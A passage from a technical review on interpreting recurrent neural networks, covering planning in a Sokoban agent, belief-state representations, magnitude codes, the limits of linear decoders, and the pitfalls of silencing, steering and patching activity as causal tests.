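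The plan also helps explain why the DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that at the start of such a circle, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 of 51% against 68%). The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start of a game removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time for computation.

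### The channels and kernels behind the plan

Decoders need a weighted sum of many units to recover the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the network stores it more simply, in individual channels. They inspected all 96 channels of the three layers and found that 59 represent paths. For example, if a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent intends to push a box right from there. Of the other 37, some hold the agent's next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

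To test this classification, the researchers repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute their activity from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the others lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

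They then examined the kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel influences another at neighbouring squares. Some kernels extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, so the agent must push right from squares 1 to 6. In an idealised version of the mechanism, the "right" channel develops as follows:

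| Updates | Active squares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Growing the path only from the box would take five updates. Negative input from the channels that mark targets stops the path from going past square 7. Obstacles also produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases its last few squares and lets another route emerge. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights that cause this inhibition.

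This account explains several things that the decoders could not:

- Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The decoded variable gives only the next push, but the network has separate long-term channels that hold the later one.
- The agent prefers short routes even though the strength of a path's activity doesn't reflect its length. Short paths simply connect first.
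- Interventions based on decoders were weaker than they could have been, because the decoders also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. On the best-case measure, changing the path channels directly raised success from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent.

It also led to the successful prediction that making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong would stabilise longer paths. This change allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls) to solve a 40 × 40 level.

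The detailed analysis covers one trained network, although four others had the same kinds of channels and kernels. The DRC's architecture also makes the analysis unusually easy, because each unit belongs to a known square. In an ordinary GRU, a researcher would first have to find out which combinations of units correspond to which places.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained DRC and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The team recovered 76% of 11 findings on average. It did best on decoding and worse on interventions, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. Other systems built on the same language models recovered only 6% to 19%, partly because early on they chose unsuitable variables to decode. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban paper may have been in the models' training data, but the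 other systems' low scores suggest that recall was not the main reason for the team's success.

### What "planning" means here

For Bush and colleagues, an agent that plans must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The evidence makes it very unlikely that the DRC only reacts to each board with learned rules of thumb while the decoders work out the future moves from features of the board. A linear decoder given only one square's activity can't trace a route across the board by itself. The decoders' predictions also improved while the board stayed the same, changing a few squares produced a complete new route, and the kernels show how the network builds routes.

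It is less clear whether the DRC performs a search. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word only for generating several plans, predicting the value of each, and choosing the best. In 2024 they could not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in this sense. The 2025 analysis found that several partial routes can coexist, and that activity spreading from targets and obstacles strengthens or weakens them, somewhat as a value would. The DRC therefore meets Bush and colleagues' definition, but it evaluates plans locally, and nobody has shown that it compares complete futures.

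The 2025 analysis also calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. This label depends on treating the value-like activity as a goal, which is more debatable than the paper's account of how routes form.

Other recurrent agents plan differently. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that samples imagined sequences of actions, which is closer to search. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to collect rewards whose locations changed at every step. Linear decoders could predict the agent's location at each future step from the hidden state, even for starting locations left out of the decoders' training. The recurrent weights between the hidden-state directions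 for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of possible moves, compared with 0.72 for maps of other environments. These networks store where the agent will be after a given number of steps, whereas the DRC stores which way to go from a given square. Networks trained on tasks with simpler rewards did not reliably develop such a representation, so the form of a plan depends on the task as well as the architecture.

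### Belief states

The DRC sees the whole board, but many agents have to act on incomplete information. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible hidden states of the world, given everything observed so far. After each observation o, the belief in state i becomes

b(i) ∝ P(o | i) × Σⱼ P(i | j) b_old(j).

The sum predicts how the world may have changed since the last step, and the first factor gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely.

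Suppose an odour is followed by a reward of size 1 on 90% of trials, and the reward is equally likely to come one, two or three steps later. Each step without a reward makes it more likely that none is coming. If we ignore later trials and any discount for delay, the expected reward equals the believed probability that a reward is still coming. The prediction error is the difference between the actual reward and this expectation.

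| Steps already passed without reward | Belief that a reward is coming | Prediction error if it comes at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | – |

Dopamine neurons in mice show a similar pattern. When rewards were sometimes missing, the neurons responded more strongly to later rewards. When a reward always came, they responded less strongly to later ones. In that case, doubt about whether the reward will come doesn't build up, and the expected value rises as the reward gets closer. These results suggested that the brain computes beliefs and then uses them to predict reward.

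### Beliefs in networks trained to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a network could do this without being designed to compute beliefs. They trained GRUs with 50 units on the two odour tasks to predict future reward through a linear readout of the hidden state, with only the odours and rewards as input. After training, the networks' prediction errors matched those of a model that used exact beliefs, and reproduced the opposite patterns in the dopamine recordings.

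They then added a little noise to each unit, to prevent overfitting, and fitted a linear map from the hidden state to the 25 probabilities of the belief state. The map explained 61% of the variance in beliefs when rewards always came and 67% when some were missing. For the same networks before training, the figures were 38% and 41%.

Other results from the paper limit what this shows. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, but their beliefs were much harder to decode, so the task doesn't require a full belief state. Random networks with suitably scaled weights and a trained readout predicted reward almost as well as trained networks, and beliefs could be decoded from their hidden states. A match with dopamine recordings therefore can't show that a network has learned to represent beliefs.

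The networks' dynamics distinguished trained from untrained networks better. Between trials, the hidden state of a trained network settled at a fixed point. An odour pushed the state away from this point, and it should return after 14 steps, when the last possible reward time has passed. After a reward, it should return in about 10 steps, the minimum wait before the next odour. In every trained network, the state took longer to return after an odour than after a reward. In the best random networks, it took about 200 steps in both cases.

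Even this result doesn't establish that the networks represent probabilities as such. In the odour tasks, the correct belief depends only on which event came last and how long ago. A network that tracks only these two things could produce both the dynamics and the decoding results. A task that requires the network to combine several uncertain observations would be a stronger test.

What a network represents also depends on what it is trained to predict. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) cites a theoretical result that a recurrent network can predict the next symbol in a sequence optimally only if its state contains everything about the past that helps predict the entire future. Predicting reward can require much less, as the two-unit networks show. The same paper notes that a network can solve its task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

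Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear recurrent network can track the logarithms of beliefs exactly if the hidden state of the world changes deterministically. This may be one reason beliefs are linearly decodable. In the simplest case, the state never changes. If two observations each favour state A over state B by 3 to 1, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, but their logarithms add, which a linear update can do. A linear decoder of log odds may therefore succeed where a linear decoder of probabilities gives only a rough fit.

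In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that a hidden state needs to encode only the part of the belief that affects the best action. In continuous control, this is the value gradient, which measures how the expected future cost changes with each feature of the world. Their experiments give limited support to the idea that ordinary training produces this representation. Most hidden states trained on reward alone contained no more information about the gradient than a linear decoder could get from the state of the environment. This changed only when the researchers explicitly trained the networks to represent the gradient.

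Newer experiments on mice support the role of beliefs in the brain. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports that models with beliefs predicted dopamine release better than models without them when mice chose between two options whose reward probabilities switched without warning. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* found that mice also inferred hidden reward probabilities, but manipulating dopamine did not cause the changes in belief. This fits the idea that recurrent activity updates beliefs while dopamine reflects the resulting prediction errors. Recordings from the cortex could test the idea more directly. If the cortex learns as Hennig and colleagues' networks did, its response to an odour should last longer when a reward always follows than when it only sometimes does. A random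 network should respond similarly in both tasks.

### Loops in the hidden states of agents

An agent's dynamics are harder to analyse because its next input depends on its actions. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treated the agent and its environment as one system. In one of its tasks, an agent explored a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the maze.

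After a few attempts, the agent settled on a route, and its hidden state traced nearly the same closed loop on every run. To measure stability, the researchers ran two copies of the system with a tiny difference δ between them and averaged

λ = log(δ_next / δ).

If the difference halves at every step, λ is −0.69. Trained networks had negative values, so small disturbances faded and the system returned to its loop. This makes the loop a limit cycle, the repeating counterpart of a stable fixed point. Random networks had positive values. The pattern held for simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba architecture, in mazes and several video games.

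The loops are not very surprising, because an agent that repeats a route receives repeating inputs, and a network in which disturbances fade will respond to them with repeating activity. It is more informative that similar routes had similar loops. Li and colleagues matched directions in the space of routes with directions in the space of hidden states, and found correlations above 0.7 for ten pairs of directions. In a random network made to produce the same actions, the correlations collapsed after the third pair.

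They also tested whether agents use these directions. They gave an agent a hidden state from the best loop for its maze, but kept the part along the matched directions and randomised the rest. The agent then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the matched directions removed this advantage. A small part of the hidden state's activity therefore carries information about the maze that the agent can use. However, all these tasks consisted of repeated attempts. Li and colleagues expect that agents in tasks without such repetition may instead settle into fixed points or chaotic activity.

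## Information that linear decoders and dominant components miss

Suppose a network stores two bits, b₁ and b₂, each 1 or −1, in a single number:

h = b₁ + 0.1 b₂.

| h | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold at 0 recovers b₁ perfectly. The value of b₂ alternates along the line, so any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the four cases, and a linear decoder of b₂ can't exceed 75% accuracy. Yet b₂ is easy to recover by decoding b₁, subtracting its contribution from h, and taking the sign of what remains.

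This code tolerates little noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the two-step accuracy for b₂ to 84%, so the code is more plausible in a noiseless network than in cortex.

### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this kind in GRUs. The networks read up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then had to repeat them. During repetition, each symbol a network produced became its next input. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, and networks with 128 or more units repeated nearly all of them.

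Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about the hidden state at the end of the input. The first was that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions, and the second was that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. To test these two, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions or pairs. They then replaced some of these dimensions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network's output changed to match.

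The third hypothesis came from the gates. In a network with 1,024 units, different units stopped accepting input at different positions, so each group of units preserved a different part of the sequence. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, and each new symbol entered the hidden state with less weight than the one before. This suggested that the symbol sets the direction of what the network adds, and the position sets its size. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, they changed the hidden state to

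h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E_B − E_A),

where E_A and E_B are learned vectors for the two symbols, s(j) is a learned scale for each unit, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. The main term in s(j) changes exponentially with position.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
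| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The scores are the proportion of interventions after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

A simplified model shows how a network can read such a code. If each symbol enters with 0.4 times the weight of the previous one, the sequence A, C, B produces

h = A + 0.4 C + 0.16 B.

The output layer picks the strongest symbol, A. The network then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves C as the strongest, and so on. Later symbols can't outweigh an earlier one even if they are all the same, because 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … stays below 0.67. Csordás and colleagues built this model and trained only its symbol vectors and output layer. It was perfectly accurate in all five runs.

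The code depends on whether the network receives its own outputs as input. A linear decoder could recover the sequence from the hidden states of 64-unit networks with 89% accuracy when they lacked this feedback, but with only 1% accuracy when they had it. On the networks with feedback, an ordinary nonlinear decoder (a small feedforward network) reached only 4%, while a decoder that subtracted one symbol at a time reached 97%. Even a flexible decoder can therefore miss information that the network uses.

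### The linear representation hypothesis

These results bear on the linear representation hypothesis, a widely used assumption that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activities. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current popularity of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed it. The strong version applies to all features and the weak version only to some. The small GRUs are a counterexample to the strong version. They use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, so "C in second place" has no direction of its own.

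The GRUs refute the idea that every feature can be read out linearly, but they do not contradict every formulation of the hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by writing the hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. The magnitude code fits this formula, with 0.4 C as the vector for "C in second place", and so does b₁ + 0.1 b₂. A network can thus add features together and still produce a state that no linear decoder can separate.

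These results also don't show that magnitude codes are common. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations. A network with 1,024 units has room for a separate direction for each combination, but one with 48 units does not. The smaller network does have room for a magnitude code, which needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that large language models face similar pressure because they have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions. A magnitude code also suits sequences recalled in order. It would be a poor general memory, because the network has to remove the first four symbols to reach the fifth.

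The success of the magnitude intervention doesn't identify the code either, since it also worked in the largest networks, where the linear intervention was perfect. Csordás and colleagues think it worked there because a mixture of scales across units can imitate gates that close at different times. The evidence for a magnitude code is strong in the small networks because the linear interventions failed there.

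A later experiment suggests that magnitude is only part of the code in some networks. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied an LSTM with 128 units that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. Each sound again changed the network's state less when it came later in a word. The direction of the change also varied with position. For the same sound, the directions were similar at neighbouring positions and almost perpendicular at distant ones.

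Momeni and colleagues then replaced single sounds by intervening on the network's state. When the result should have been a nonsense word, the original magnitude formula succeeded 63% of the time, and a formula that combined shrinking with rotation succeeded 72%. Swapping a separate subspace for each position never worked. Rotation helped most at late positions, where magnitudes are too similar to distinguish positions well. These results come from a single trained network.

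In recordings from 59 electrodes in human auditory cortex, Momeni and colleagues found that the change in activity from one speech sound to the next also became smaller later in a word. Differences in how predictable the sounds were did not explain this decrease. The decrease is weak evidence that the cortex stores sequences by magnitude, because responses could shrink even if they preserved no trace of earlier sounds.

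Whether a feature counts as linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear decoders distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, the same equal-or-different combination that linear decoders failed to read in earlier examples. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels would have concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

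Lee and colleagues also point out that the weak hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can respond to a counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some" the hypothesis covers. They propose that each claim specify the network, layer, feature, data and tolerated error, and say whether it is about the information being present or being used.

### Features with little variance

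Analyses dominated by high-variance signals can miss information that is easy to decode. Suppose two units represent the bits b₁ and b₂ with activities b₁ and 0.3 b₂. Without noise, a linear decoder recovers both bits perfectly, but b₁ accounts for 92% of the variance. The first principal component contains only b₁, and a regression that predicts the activity from b₁ alone explains that 92%. Similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between conditions in two systems, also largely misses b₂. The distances in this network correlate at 0.999 with those in a network that represents only b₁, and at −0.45 with those in a network that represents only b₂.

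Training can produce this imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a feedforward network with 32 binary inputs to compute two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new data, with the same kind of linear output for each. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

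A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced the activity to these two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but it was at chance for the hard feature until they kept at least four components. The network used the hard feature's signal to produce this output despite the signal's low variance. Shifting the activity along the hard feature's direction reversed the output for that feature without changing the other, and this took a smaller shift than reversing the output for the easy feature.

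The effect on comparisons between networks can be worse. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

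The 2024 experiments suggest two main causes of the gap in variance between easy and hard features. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods use different intermediate variables, so the activity behind the hard feature is spread over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

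How common a feature is in the training data and where it comes in a sequence of outputs also affect how much variance it accounts for. One exception was a kind of image network in which an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, even though colour was easier to learn. The experiments covered ordinary feedforward networks, image networks and transformers, but no recurrent networks of the kind discussed here. The same causes could easily operate in a recurrent network, since it also learns by gradually adjusting its weights, but how large the imbalance would be is unknown.

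A different similarity measure would not necessarily solve the problem. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues note that ignoring variance would give equal weight to every direction, including the many that have no effect on the output. Interventions don't fully solve it either, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based methods. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour and looking for the activity behind each part of it. Researchers who did this for the network above would quickly see that the dominant component can't explain the hard answers.

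### The argument from homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system computes with encrypted data without decrypting them, so an observer can't read the variables it uses. A simple version adds digits. Each digit is encrypted by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With the secret digits 9 and 5, the numbers 3 and 4 become 2 and 9. Anyone can add the encrypted numbers and keep the last digit, which is 1. Someone who knows the secret digits can then subtract 9 and 5, adding 10 whenever a result is negative, to get the correct sum, 7. Full schemes do the same for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, and each intermediate result stays encrypted.

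The example proves that a system can carry out a systematic computation without representing any of its variables in a readable format. So even if every decoder fails, the system may still be computing with the variable. But the example gives no reason to think that trained networks work this way. Encrypted computation is very slow, and ordinary training does not reward a network for making its variables unreadable. A network with a linear output layer also has to represent its answers in a linearly readable format by the end.

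### Small components that correct errors

In a recurrent network, a component with little variance can have a large effect because its influence adds up over time. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent agents to find a reward on a 200-unit virtual track. At each step, the agent either stopped or moved forward at a random speed, which it then received as input. It earned a reward by stopping between 95 and 105. A signal marked this zone on half of the trials. On the others, the agent had to track its location by adding up its movements. An error of 0.5 units per step would grow to 25 units after 50 steps, two and a half times the width of the zone.

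The first two principal components of the hidden state encoded location and influenced behaviour. When Hawes and Nolan held them at values for places far from the reward, the agent never stopped. When they held them at values for places at or just before the reward zone, it stopped all along the track.

The agent needed the first 15 components, not just these two, to earn more than 99% of rewards, and more than 35 when its speeds differed from those in training. The sixth component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced success on unmarked trials by 93%. Activity stayed within its normal range during this intervention, so the failure was not simply caused by pushing the network into an unnatural state.

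Hawes and Nolan then split the recurrent weights into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest. The two strongest generated the location signal. With only the first five, the network received more than 75% of rewards at the usual speeds, but it needed at least 224 to exceed 99% and more than 128 to stop accurately at new speeds.

The weaker matrices corrected errors in the location signal. After a sudden change of speed, the signal was wrong even in the intact network, but it returned to the correct value at the next step. When Hawes and Nolan removed all but the two strongest matrices just before that step, the error remained. When they blocked the weaker components' influence on either one of the two location components, rewards on unmarked trials eventually fell to zero. They found a similar correction in agents that navigated a two-dimensional maze.

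This is good evidence that low-dimensional activity can depend on high-rank weights. It does not show that the task requires such weights, because a network restricted to low rank throughout training might learn another solution. The result is also a reason to be careful about reducing activity to its leading components before analysing it. Mante and colleagues did this to reduce noise in their monkey recordings, but in a noiseless network the discarded components may include the corrections that make the network accurate.

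### The case for linear methods

Linear decoders remain a sensible first choice because they have recovered many variables in the studies described so far, and interventions along linear directions have often changed behaviour as predicted. Lee and colleagues' survey lists many more successes in language models, including sentiment, the locations of places and political perspective.

Nonlinear methods also bring back the problem of decoders that compute a variable themselves, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions don't solve it. Researchers usually look for a rotation of the activity after which certain dimensions behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers can use any invertible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that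 solves a task matches every algorithm for it. In their experiments, flexible functions achieved a perfect match even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the models were trained.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose polynomial decoders as a controlled step beyond linear ones. Two networks can have identical outputs even if the coordinates of their last hidden layers differ by an invertible linear map and a shift, so a family of decoders should not depend on the choice of coordinates. They prove that, among families of decoders that form a finite-dimensional linear space, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear decoders are the degree-1 case. On a task involving agreement between words, adding a simple degree-2 term raised the AUC by 17 to 20 points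 in several language models.

A polynomial decoder can solve the problem at the start of this section, because h³ − h has the same sign as b₂ in all four cases. But a third bit with a weight of 0.01 would require degree 7, and the required degree roughly doubles with each further bit. With 64 units, a general polynomial of degree 3 has 47,905 coefficients. Subtracting one symbol at a time is much simpler for a long sequence stored by magnitude.

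Csordás and colleagues found the magnitude code by inspecting the gates, writing down a specific formula and testing it with interventions, not by making their decoders more flexible. The formula was restrictive enough to fail. In 64-unit networks without feedback, interventions based on it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 95% for the linear intervention on pairs of symbols.

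## Testing whether decoded information is used

Decoding studies often infer that activity represents a variable because a decoder can read the variable from it, and then infer that the system uses the variable. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the first inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. On this definition, decoding accuracy alone can't show that activity represents a variable, because there must also be evidence that the system uses it.

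### Why decodable information may be unused

The case for the dictum rests on the downstream-neuron argument. If a linear decoder resembles the way neurons read one another, whatever it can read should be available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder can resemble a neuron and still exploit differences that no neuron uses. For example, V1 represents orientation, and Kamitani and Tong's decoder read it from fMRI scans of early visual cortex, but neuroscientists disagree about why such decoders work. Voxels may sample the columns of orientation-selective cells slightly unevenly, V1's map of the visual field may favour some orientations, or the decoder may pick up responses to the edges of the striped pattern that participants saw. In that last case, the decoder succeeds without reading the orientation columns.

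Comparing accuracies between areas doesn't solve the problem. In one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, the direction of motion was decoded with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for visual motion, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. A failure to decode information from an area doesn't reliably show that the information is absent, either. In monkeys, fMRI decoders could not tell faces apart using areas whose single neurons distinguish them well.

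Researchers can read an artificial network's units directly, so they avoid the problem of coarse voxels. But a decoder can still use any difference in the units' activity, which is why it succeeds on random networks.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses language model refusals to show which evidence supports which claim. If activity at one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new kinds of request.

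### Linking decoded activity to behaviour

Researchers can look for signs that the brain uses decoded information, without intervening on its activity, by testing whether a decoder's output predicts behaviour. A linear decoder's threshold forms a boundary in the space of neural activity patterns. If the brain bases a decision on the same information, images that evoke activity far from the boundary should be easy to categorise, and people should respond to them faster.

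Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) tested this prediction across the visual system in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They trained decoders on small clusters of neighbouring voxels in two groups of 15 people who viewed pictures of objects. For each pair of categories, 50 other people sorted the same pictures as fast as they could.

| Categories | Voxels where decoding worked | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
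|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first experiment) | 11,745 | 6,410, for animate objects only |
| Animate or inanimate (second experiment) | 8,824 | 2,015, for animate objects only |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226, for faces only |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

Animacy was decodable along the whole ventral stream, the pathway involved in recognising objects. The share of voxels linked to reaction time rose from early to late areas.

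This is evidence that the brain uses only some of the decodable information, but a correlation with reaction time can underestimate or overestimate what it uses. Grootswagers and colleagues calculated each correlation from the pictures in one category only, so they could have missed weak links. They also stress that a correlation does not imply a causal link. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (Ritchie and Op de Beeck, 2019) points out that earlier studies of this kind had not separated animacy from visual features such as shape. Activity in an early area may also correlate with behaviour because later areas transform it into a usable format, even if the brain never reads the variable from the early area directly.

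### Silencing parts of a brain

Silencing an area tests its causal role, but the result can depend on how long the silencing lasts. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) used a drug to silence Nif in zebra finches, which sing a learned courtship song. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, another song area. The birds' songs soon resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds. Yet other birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang almost as before when they resumed singing two days later. They had not practised in between, so they had not relearned the song.

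Recordings from HVC resolve the contradiction. Its activity fell sharply just after the researchers damaged Nif, then recovered within days, along with the song. HVC apparently needs a certain level of input to produce the song, and it can adjust when that level drops. Experiments on rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, produced a similar conflict. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but one of these rats performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

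The same mistake is easy to make in an artificial network. Suppose a unit v is 1 or −1, another unit m is always 2, and the network answers "yes" if v + m is greater than 2. Setting m to zero makes the answer "no" every time, although m carries no information about v. Setting m to its average, 2, changes nothing, so the average is a safer replacement than zero. A network with fixed weights also can't adjust over several days the way HVC did.

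Silencing part of the brain can also have too little effect to reveal that the part is used. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced the premotor cortex of mice that were preparing a movement. The activity that drives the planned movement soon returned when they silenced one hemisphere, but not when they silenced both. Cutting the connection between the hemispheres showed that each could maintain the preparatory activity alone, and that the intact side normally corrects the other. Silencing only one hemisphere could therefore make that hemisphere look unnecessary even though it holds a copy of the plan.

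Compensation can also develop over days. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that suppressing one hemisphere severely impaired eye movements on the first day but no longer affected them on later days. Suppressing the other hemisphere as well brought the impairment back.

### Removing a decoded direction

In an artificial network, a researcher can remove one decoded variable instead of silencing a whole area. If the decoder has weights w, the simplest method removes the part of the hidden state that lies along w:

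h′ = h − w (w·h) / |w|².

The decoder's output is now zero for every input. If the network's behaviour stays the same, it may not have needed the variable.

The variable can survive this operation, however. Take the two channels from Haufe and colleagues' example, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, with decoder weights (1, −1). The decoder's output is the signal, and removing it along w changes both channels to

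½ signal + noise.

The second channel had no signal before the intervention and now has some. It is better to subtract the output along the activation pattern a:

h′ = h − a (w·h) / (w·a).

Here a is (1, 0), so both channels then contain only noise. For a least-squares decoder, this version removes every linear correlation between the variable and the units.

Removing a variable from a vector may leave a nonlinear trace, or a copy at another time step or in another vector. In an LSTM, removing a variable from the hidden state leaves the cell state unchanged, and the variable can return to the hidden state through the output gate at the next step. A network can also recompute a variable from its input. In the Sokoban experiments, the board stayed visible, so the researchers had to erase the path channels repeatedly.

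Researchers can repeat the removal at every step and train a new decoder each time to check whether any of the decoded information is left. But the more directions they remove, the more likely they are to damage other variables. Removing the same number of random directions gives a useful comparison.

### Shifting the state along a direction

A shift adds a multiple of a direction w to the hidden state, h′ = h + βw, to test whether behaviour changes as the decoder predicts. Such shifts corrected some of the LSTM's agreement errors and rerouted the Sokoban agent.

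This test can mislead because the shifted state may be one the network never produces by itself. In the two-unit model of motion and colour, a real motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state, which moves the final choice by 2 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context. Suppose a decoder reads the latest pulse from the second unit alone, because the first also holds older evidence. A shift along the decoder's weights then adds (0, 1), which moves the final choice by 1 in the motion context and by −1 in the colour context. Because the shift changes only the second unit, a researcher would wrongly conclude that motion influences choices about colour.

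A small shift in activity may fade before the network responds, while a very large one can disrupt behaviour whatever its direction. Researchers should therefore try several sizes, compare each with random shifts of the same size, and check that the shifted activities stay within their normal range.

### Swapping in a state from another input

A swap, often called activation patching, replaces activity in one run with activity from another, so the new values are at least ones the network has produced. Swapping the whole state of a recurrent network is uninformative, though, because the update rule uses only the state and the input. If both runs receive the same later inputs, the recipient run will continue exactly as the donor run did, whatever variables the state contains.

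A partial swap is more informative but can produce an impossible combination of activities. In the earlier example with activities (c, v, cv), suppose c and v are both 1, so the state is (1, 1, 1). Swapping in only the first unit from a run with c = −1 gives (−1, 1, 1). The third unit should now be −1 but is still 1, so a later stage that reads it would respond as if c had not changed.

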